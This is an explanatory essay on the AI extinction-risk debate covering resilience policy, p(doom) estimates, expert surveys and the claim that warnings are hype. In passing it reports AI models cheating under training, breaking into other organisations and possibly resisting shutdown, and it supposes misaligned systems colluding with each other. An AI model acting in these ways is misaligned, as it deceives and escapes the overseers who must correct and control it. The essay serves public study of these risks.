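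### Resilience as policy

O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI safety does not require "extraordinary steps like pausing AI or banning open source AI". He and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster. They contrast this with nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands.

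In the newsletter, they argue that nonproliferation worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match leading models within months. They also object that restrictions fall on people who have done no harm and are often based on predictions of damage that nobody has seen yet. This argument doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adapt.

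Some people who worry more about catastrophe also favour resilience. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner points out that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She wants governments to use that interval, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences. But she criticises supporters of open AI models who show that restrictions won't work but don't address the danger that remains.

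The AI Futures Project objects that the argument for resilience assumes the defenders' AI is aligned with them. If both sides' systems are misaligned, they might make a deal with each other. It also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to set catastrophic misalignment aside as a "speculative" risk, one whose true size might be zero. It compares this with early March 2020, when some people doubted forecasts of a coronavirus disaster because those forecasts rested on unproven assumptions.

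More data would help with this argument but probably wouldn't end it. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how far ahead to plan, or how much freedom to restrict before they know whether a danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor think planning beyond the world they describe would be futile, as it would have been to plan for computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project replies that if the crisis is 50 years away, today's children will have to deal with it, and they will wish someone had started earlier.

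### Can language models get there?

LeCun rejects the premise that developers may soon build superintelligence, because he thinks most use the wrong method. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has argued for years that learning to predict text doesn't teach a system enough about the physical world to plan and act in it. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity below that of an asteroid strike.

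Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, makes a broader version of the claim. The day after the Anthropic employees' posts of September 2026, he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic can't create superintelligence. He thinks many key innovations are still missing and that larger language models won't supply them. The companies hope their models will find these innovations themselves, which he dismisses as a story Silicon Valley has been telling since the 1960s.

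A reader replied that frontier models had gone from under 2% early in the year to completely solving ARC-AGI-3 in September. In this test, the player has to work out unfamiliar environments that people can solve. The reader's claim slightly overstates the results. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on its standard set-up and 99.9% on one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Both scores are enormous improvements on the best score in March, which was about 0.5%.

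The result makes it hard to argue that language models only repeat what they have memorised. It mostly doesn't affect LeCun's narrower claim about the physical world, because ARC-AGI-3 takes place on a screen. If he is right, the danger may be further off, but it remains, since another method could succeed where language models fail. Newport doesn't say which innovations are missing, so it is hard to know what would count against him. He is right that people have predicted self-improving machines for decades, but companies have only recently been able to report AI systems leading a substantial part of their research.

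Newport takes the Hugging Face breach seriously, but unlike people who fear extinction, he thinks it shows what reckless companies do. He compares OpenAI's experiment to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but still wants outside intervention because he doesn't trust the companies to reform themselves.

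Another objection is that language models don't want anything, so they have no goal to protect from correction. Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, gets this argument from a blogger with experience of AI. Older game-playing systems learned by reinforcement, and one could say that they wanted to win, but this method worked only in small, simple worlds such as video games, and language models came from a different technique. The argument is weaker than it was a few years ago, because developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too. OpenAI found that this training had strengthened the habit of cheating in the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. Still, nobody has shown that today's models have a goal that lasts across tasks and is worth defending against their developers, which is much more than wanting to pass a test.

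### Catastrophe without extinction

Khlaaf says evidence is missing for the last steps of the argument, from a dangerous system to the death of everyone. An unreliable model could cause a nuclear accident without being superintelligent or having goals of its own. She and the Stanford philosopher Rob Reich, who both took part in a WIRED panel in November 2026, take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but neither finds the case for extinction convincing. The year's security failures support the worry about unreliable systems, but they aren't evidence for or against the claim that an AI could kill everyone.

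A reply to Miotti in the magazine Persuasion, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, accepts that AI could help someone design a deadly virus but adds that it could also help design a vaccine against all such viruses. Holding AI back might therefore leave people more exposed to pandemics, asteroids and climate change. This is a serious drawback of a ban, and a fair comparison would include it. But the benefits come from AI that does what people want, so the argument depends on solving alignment.

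Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. Over the past few generations, people have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and it has survived. The article grants that each prediction needs its own assessment. A long run of failed predictions is a reason to ask for good evidence, but it can't show that the next one is wrong, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it.

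In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball says the real dispute is about framing, and he declines to argue about probabilities. He thinks journalists accept the warnings because they assume that the people who build AI must know best. When Hinton defended a figure above 10% on the BBC's *Newsnight*, for example, the presenter's only response was "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has encouraged this deference by presenting its founders as geniuses whose work nobody else can understand.

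Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on how governments, armies and economies would respond to it. But asking who states the premises doesn't refute any of them. His own history of the idea also counts against the claim that the industry imposed it, because he traces the warnings back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. Progress in AI can't really test his objection, though the warnings depend less on AI developers' authority now that outsiders have investigated a breach.

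### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025 several people from the two camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. That November Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Kokotajlo and others from AI 2027, in the magazine Asterisk.

Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with AI 2027 depends on what both sides call strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, it won't be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their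 view would then have failed. Neither side expected strong AGI before 2029. The three AI 2027 authors gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

They also agree that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems. Both want independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They think it would be dangerous for a company to achieve rapid AI self-improvement in secret, and they want governments to watch for it.

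Some of the most debated evidence would not help decide between the two views. Both sides thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028, so this year's scores fit either view. Neither side would be very surprised if an AI system still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

The two views make different predictions about what will happen once AI does most AI research. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits. Anthropic's 26% figure measures how much of the work AI leads, but the useful figure for testing these predictions would be how much faster new capabilities arrive as a result. The signatories said they were still working on measures that could distinguish the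 two outcomes in advance.

Narayanan has also suggested a test that ordinary users could judge. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues acknowledged "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. In the same post they questioned Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900, because the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Kapoor and Narayanan would find it much harder to explain an assistant that could take over an unfamiliar office job on its first morning without such long instructions.

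## What does a stated chance of extinction mean?

On the BBC in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton defended his estimate of a 10% risk of extinction within a decade and also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The two remarks are compatible because his 10% is a degree of belief, not a measured frequency.

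An insurer who gives a driver a 10% chance of an accident has counted accidents among similar drivers. There are no records of other species that built superintelligence, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% means that they expect it about as strongly as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. People can usually test a belief like that by offering bets on it, but nobody who bet on extinction could collect. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that people who give such numbers, as he does himself, are "just giving you their gut feeling".

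### Building a number from parts

Some people try to improve on a gut feeling by splitting the question into steps and estimating each one. Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known attempt in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps had already happened, so he could multiply the probabilities.

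| What has to be true by 2070 | Chance, given the rows above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
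| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Both figures include outcomes in which people permanently lose power but survive, so neither is an estimate of the chance of extinction.

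The result depends heavily on the two rows at 40%, which are about alignment and control. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith on everything else gets 21% if they put both at 80%, and 0.3% if they put both at 10%. Carlsmith ran similar tests with low and high values for all the steps and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

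Carlsmith also worried about the method. A person who had just watched AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage would probably become much more pessimistic about what came next, and that change is hard to imagine in advance. People are also reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate. He tried regrouping his argument into three steps and still got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in six. A catastrophe could also happen by a route that skips one of his steps, so the product is strictly a lower bound. He thought such routes might add a percentage point or two.

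Corrections for bias can matter more than the original calculation. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* takes its title from a blogger's revised estimate. The blogger first multiplied the probabilities of 11 claims and got 37.5%, which felt far too high, then adjusted for various biases and got 3.38%. A year later, after changing some of the inputs, the blogger reached 17.42%. The decimal places come from the multiplication and don't mean that anyone knows the risk that precisely.

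A single percentage can also hide what a person believes. Suppose you are 90% sure that the risk is 0.1%, but think there is a 10% chance that alignment is very hard and the risk is 50%. Your average is about 5%, although you think the true risk is probably fifty times smaller. Bates makes this point about estimates made by multiplying in general in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. His average is 1.6%, but he warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

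### What the surveys measured

Most of the figures attributed to "AI researchers" come from a survey that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues responded, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

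AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, so the results don't reflect the Hugging Face breach or anything else that happened in 2025 and 2026. The median estimate had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

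A different question in the 2023 survey produced a lower average. Researchers divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a mean of 9% and a median of 5% for "extremely bad". Respondents may have thought harder about the good outcomes when they had to assign probabilities to those too.

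In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts spent months exchanging arguments with superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'.

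The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and a world where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

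AI safety specialists give higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Deadline | Median |
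|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
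| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The last column alone is not enough to rank these groups by pessimism. One person at the February summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another AI safety researcher later put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague who thought a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying those gives about 9% for extinction, so the same person could honestly be quoted at 35% or at 9%.

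Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcome could be similarly bad. This is also a fair question about the survey wording, because respondents had to decide for themselves how much disempowerment counts.

The word "catastrophe" can cover events much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Their examples of a catastrophe included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. FRI's experts estimated the chance of a far worse event by 2030 at 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress.

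Deadlines cause as much confusion as definitions. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a risk of more than 10% "this decade", while the article itself has "within the next decade", which lasts until 2036. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the total risk by 2100 would be about 54%. But most people who worry about superintelligence expect the risk to be highest around the time developers first build it, and much lower afterwards if people survive and are still in control.

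Some estimates also depend on what people do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two examples. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. The two may disagree less than it seems, because Irving's figure could include the chance that governments step in. Carlsmith's does, since he lowered several of his probabilities because he expected people to react to early accidents.

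### Who chose to answer

For its latest survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, and one reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had not opened the survey. Scientific American made a broader criticism in its headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

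The data can't rule out that unworried researchers were less likely to respond. If everyone who didn't respond would have answered below 10%, the share of invited researchers giving 10% or more would fall from 51% to about 4%. That is an extreme assumption, and some of the missing answers could raise the share instead. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think it underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, who publish less than they used to. Some of those researchers are among the most worried people in the field. The survey is weak evidence about what the typical published AI researcher thinks, though it is good evidence that hundreds of them think the risk is serious.

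Self-selection can be much stronger in other groups. People who came to a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The organisers of the February summit picked people who already work on existential risk. The tournament may have had a similar problem, if people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. But the superforecasters gave the lowest estimates, so selection can't explain the whole pattern.

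Language models' answers don't clarify what a stated chance of extinction means. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their answers matched the researchers' latest median, but he warns that they are not independent judgements. The models probably learned them partly from published surveys.

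### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think governments should ignore all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate the chance of extinction is to count similar events, which forecasters call a reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often large ones should happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies,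 governments and superintelligent systems will behave.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that without either of these, the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread in the tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times lower. The forecasters' written explanations relied mostly on speculation that anyone might offer.

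A forecaster could instead ask to be trusted because of past successes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict. One always reports it. The other does the same but rounds anything below 1% up to 1%, even a one-in-a-million danger. The exaggeration affects only about one event in a hundred, and each time it worsens the forecaster's score only slightly under the usual scoring rules. Even with the most sensitive of those rules, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be confident which of the two was better.

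This is a strong argument against trusting anyone who claims to know that the risk is 1% rather than 0.0001%, but a weaker one against figures of 10%. By the same formula, detecting a forecaster who never went below 10% would take roughly ten thousand forecasts, which is a lot but not absurd. The larger problem is that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event unlike any other.

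Researchers' record of forecasting AI progress is little guide to how well they can estimate the chance of extinction. AI Impacts asks them when there will be an even chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024. Good forecasters should sometimes move their dates later as well as earlier, so this pattern suggests that researchers had been underestimating progress. The evidence is imperfect because the group invited changed between rounds and the answer depends on the wording. When researchers in the latest survey were asked about automating every occupation instead, the median was 2098.

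People who expected faster progress have reason to feel vindicated, but that supports only part of their argument about extinction. In Carlsmith's calculation, progress mostly affects the first row, and changing that row from 65% to 100% raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. The rest of the risk depends on alignment, incentives and how people respond, none of which is tested by a correct prediction about a benchmark. Faster progress could still raise the risk indirectly by leaving less time to prepare, which is the main reason FRI's experts gave for rating a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely in the rapid world.

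### Can a government do without an estimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be, including ones worthwhile "even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think a state should not limit people's freedom based on a guess.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody knows the risk, governments should also ask whether their policies would be good enough if it were high. Choosing only policies that make sense at a negligible risk has much the same effect as assuming the risk is negligible. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor were themselves confident that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, and asked how they could know that.

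I think this reply succeeds against a government that treats "we can't estimate it" as a reason to wait.

It doesn't show that the number should be high, and anyone who wants to restrict other people still has to meet the burden of proof that Narayanan and Kapoor place on them.

Carlsmith argues that anyone who tries to influence the future is in effect betting on it, whether or not they write down the odds. He gives his own numbers mostly because he thinks they convey his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk", which two people can agree on even if one means 1% and the other means 50%.

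People who argued for months still gave estimates that differed by more than a hundredfold, which is a good reason not to base a policy on any single figure. Breaking the estimates into steps shows where people differ. If two officials disagree mainly about whether early accidents would lead to a response, they can study how governments have reacted to past accidents, which would help more than arguing over whether the chance of extinction is 3% or 0.38%.

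In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends that policymakers also use tools that handle uncertainty without asking anyone for a probability.

### What listeners hear

Axios reports that when people in an AI laboratory give a p(doom) of 10%, they can mean that they are enormously uncertain about a technology with no precedent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He stays there because he believes his work reduces the risk.

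Researchers who state a chance of extinction do not all want AI progress to slow down. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. But when asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower one and 34% chose a faster one.

People outside the field can interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that label would fit a figure about a thousand times lower. Many others took Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% in September 2026 as a warning about safety.

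Axios compares stating a chance of extinction from AI to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Boeing could base such a figure on test flights and accident records. Nobody has comparable data for superintelligence, so the stated chance is a guess, but that is hardly reassuring.

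## Are the warnings a way of selling AI stocks?

AI executives warn of extinction, yet their companies keep attracting customers and investors. If Boeing's head of safety warned passengers in the same way, airlines would stop ordering its aircraft. Many people therefore suspect that the AI warnings help with sales. This suspicion, the hype objection, combines several claims about how a warning could make money, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

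### How fear could pay

The simplest claim is that a machine that could outwit and kill everyone would have to be extraordinarily capable, so investors who hear that a company may build one could decide that the company is worth a fortune. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now runs an AI education company, made this argument in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter published in The Batch, apparently in 2024. He wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to excite investors, the reasoning being that if it can destroy the world, "it has to be worth a lot!"

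Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had described a related habit in 2021. He called it "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and turns the promises into threats. For example, a critic who says that social media companies can control people's minds repeats what those companies would like advertisers to believe. Vinsel mainly accused academics and journalists of doing the companies' publicity for free.

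In 2023, critics began to accuse the AI industry of using the warnings to promote itself. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* argued that "the panic comes from a similar place to the hype". Its two examples were Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder whom a jury later convicted of fraud. Both had warned of an AI apocalypse, and a cynic could say that the warnings kept their names in the press. The article added that both men might sincerely believe what they said.

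A different claim is that fear leads to rules that keep competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Rules can keep smaller competitors out because much of the cost of complying is the same for every company. Suppose each developer had to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. Anthropic, which took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, could easily afford that, but a start-up that had raised $30 million would spend two-thirds of it on one year of tests.

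In October 2023, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on X of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Ng accused companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, including competitors that let anyone download their models. After Amodei's essay of September 2026, Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson said that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation and control its form. "If they can do that, they can prevent competition", he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. China's state-backed Global Times made a similar charge about competition between countries, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese technology.

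A warning might also make the company that gives it look like the safe choice. Ng imagines the sales pitch as "Unlike the dangerous AI products of my competitors, mine will be safe!" A customer would have to believe in the danger and also trust the company to handle it, which is more than the first claim requires. The pitch fits Anthropic best, since its founders left OpenAI over safety and the company has made caution part of its brand.

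Cal Newport's complaint is mostly about honesty. He lost patience in June 2026, when Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build their successors. *Dear AI Companies* asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist. Newport calls such publicity "doom trolling". He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few large shareholders.

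By September Anthropic was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and the timing made people more suspicious. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, called the new warnings "hype and puffery", according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). He also made a separate accusation, that the warnings were a "cover" for slowing growth. A company that expects disappointing sales could use a safety slowdown as an excuse.

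### A motive is not a refutation

All of this could be true and AI could still be dangerous. Suppose a drug company that wants to sell its own pill warns that a rival's pill causes heart attacks. Only trial data can show whether the rival's pill does. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about AI in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They accept that knowing whether executives profit from talking about danger helps people decide how far to trust those executives, but they deny that it has any bearing on how a superintelligence would behave.

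They also point out that the warnings are older than the companies. They say they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI and told them the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Before Amodei joined OpenAI, they advised him against his push to make AI systems ever larger. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

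This shows that nobody invented the idea to advertise ChatGPT, but it is weaker evidence about why a company repeats it now. Altman's 2015 post may also have been self-interested, because OpenAI began as a non-profit that needed donors and talented researchers, and a frightening problem can attract both.

Many of the people giving warnings have no AI company to promote. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google before he began campaigning. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Yudkowsky and Soares do have a book to sell and a non-profit that needs donations, but the ban they want would wipe out much of what AI investors own.

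The companies with the most to gain from enthusiasm about AI have generally played down the danger. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with human-level generality. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, dismissed the doomsday scenarios of September 2026 as totally unfounded, the Los Angeles Times reported. If frightening people reliably raised the value of AI companies, these executives would have a reason to emphasize the danger.

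A defender of the objection could answer that Microsoft and Nvidia already look powerful and have money. A young company that has to raise billions before it makes a profit has more reason to sound world-changing, and the executives who warn about extinction have mostly run such companies. This answer is reasonable, but it narrows the claim from the AI industry to two or three companies.

### Why not hide the danger?

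Companies that know their products are dangerous have usually kept quiet about it. A reader of Newport's post gave the example of fossil fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew their business posed grave risks and worked hard to hide them. Another reader replied that AI companies publicize the risks for the same reason, to raise their value.

Whether a warning hurts sales depends on which product it is about. An oil company that admitted the harm its petrol caused would have put people off something it was already selling. Extinction warnings are mostly about AI that nobody has built, so they need not discourage anyone from paying for a coding assistant today, and may even make it seem more impressive. The incentive changes when the danger comes from a model that customers already use. When OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into other organisations, they were reporting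 faults in their own work, which is harder to explain as advertising.

Newport's choice between stopping and lying leaves out the executives' usual defence, that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones. This belief is convenient for someone whose fortune depends on continuing, but it could still be sincere, and the person's fortune doesn't determine whether it is right. Newport wants the companies to act like ordinary makers of consumer products and assure people that they don't intend to cause existential damage. If the danger is real, such assurances would leave the public less informed.

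The claim that the AI industry spreads fear in order to get regulation that favors it was roughly tested in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB-1047. The bill would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic obtained changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Most of the industry fought it, which is some evidence against the regulatory capture claim. Ng also opposed the bill, but for a different reason. He thought it would harm open models.

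A narrower claim survives, that companies like rules they helped to write and dislike other rules. Anthropic has given investors some reason to believe this. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company told them a serious accident at any frontier developer could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic's business. A company that expects strict rules eventually might sensibly try to get milder ones first.

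### How much to discount an interested witness

A speaker's self-interest is a reason to give their warning less weight. The more likely they would be to give the same warning without believing it, the less weight it deserves.

Suppose you have no idea whether an executive really believes AI could kill everyone, so you start at 50%. If 90% of executives who believe it would say so in public, and only 10% of those who don't would, then hearing the warning should move you to 90%. Now suppose the warning is good for business, so that 60% of the non-believers would give it too. Hearing it should then move you only to 60%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. The warning is now much weaker evidence that the executive believes it, but it is still some evidence. You would need other reasons to think the belief is correct.

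Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than words, because a person who doesn't believe in the danger has less reason to make them. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is an example. A company's decision to stop training a model is another, if the pause is long enough to hurt the company.

Altman's motives are hard to judge from his public statements alone. He wrote about the end of humanity in 2015. When he testified to Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but not extinction. In September 2026 he called the risk of extinction "unacceptable". If Anyone Builds It treats the testimony as an example of executives hiding what they think from lawmakers. A cynic could say that he stoked fear while OpenAI needed a cause and stopped when regulation looked likely. The record is consistent with both accounts, and also with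 Altman changing his mind as the technology changed.

The same reason for doubt applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. Huang's company sold AI chips. LeCun worked for Meta when he accused its rivals of regulatory capture, and Meta was then giving away models that strict rules might have restricted. Ng describes himself as "strongly pro open source". He is also more careful than many people who repeat his argument. He says the motives behind any particular person's actions "are hard to guess", so he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

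A person can sincerely believe a warning and also profit from it. A doctor who opens a cancer clinic may be worried about cancer and still earn more when other people worry too. The useful question is whether the money has affected the doctor's judgement, for example by making them too sure that their clinic is the best place to go. For AI companies, the corresponding belief is that they are the right people to build the technology they warn about.

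### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. Risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in that of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, which had listed in June. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section contained about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

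In the risk factors listed in its S-1, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards. It also said that models might resist being shut down, and that new models might arrive faster than it could test them. However, the list was very broad, and also included Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's personal reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

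The length of the risk list doesn't mean much on its own. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a long and varied list of risks. They have a legal reason to, because shareholders who lose money can sue over a serious risk the company left out. A warning in this part of a prospectus protects the company from such lawsuits, so it is poor evidence that the company is using fear to attract investors.

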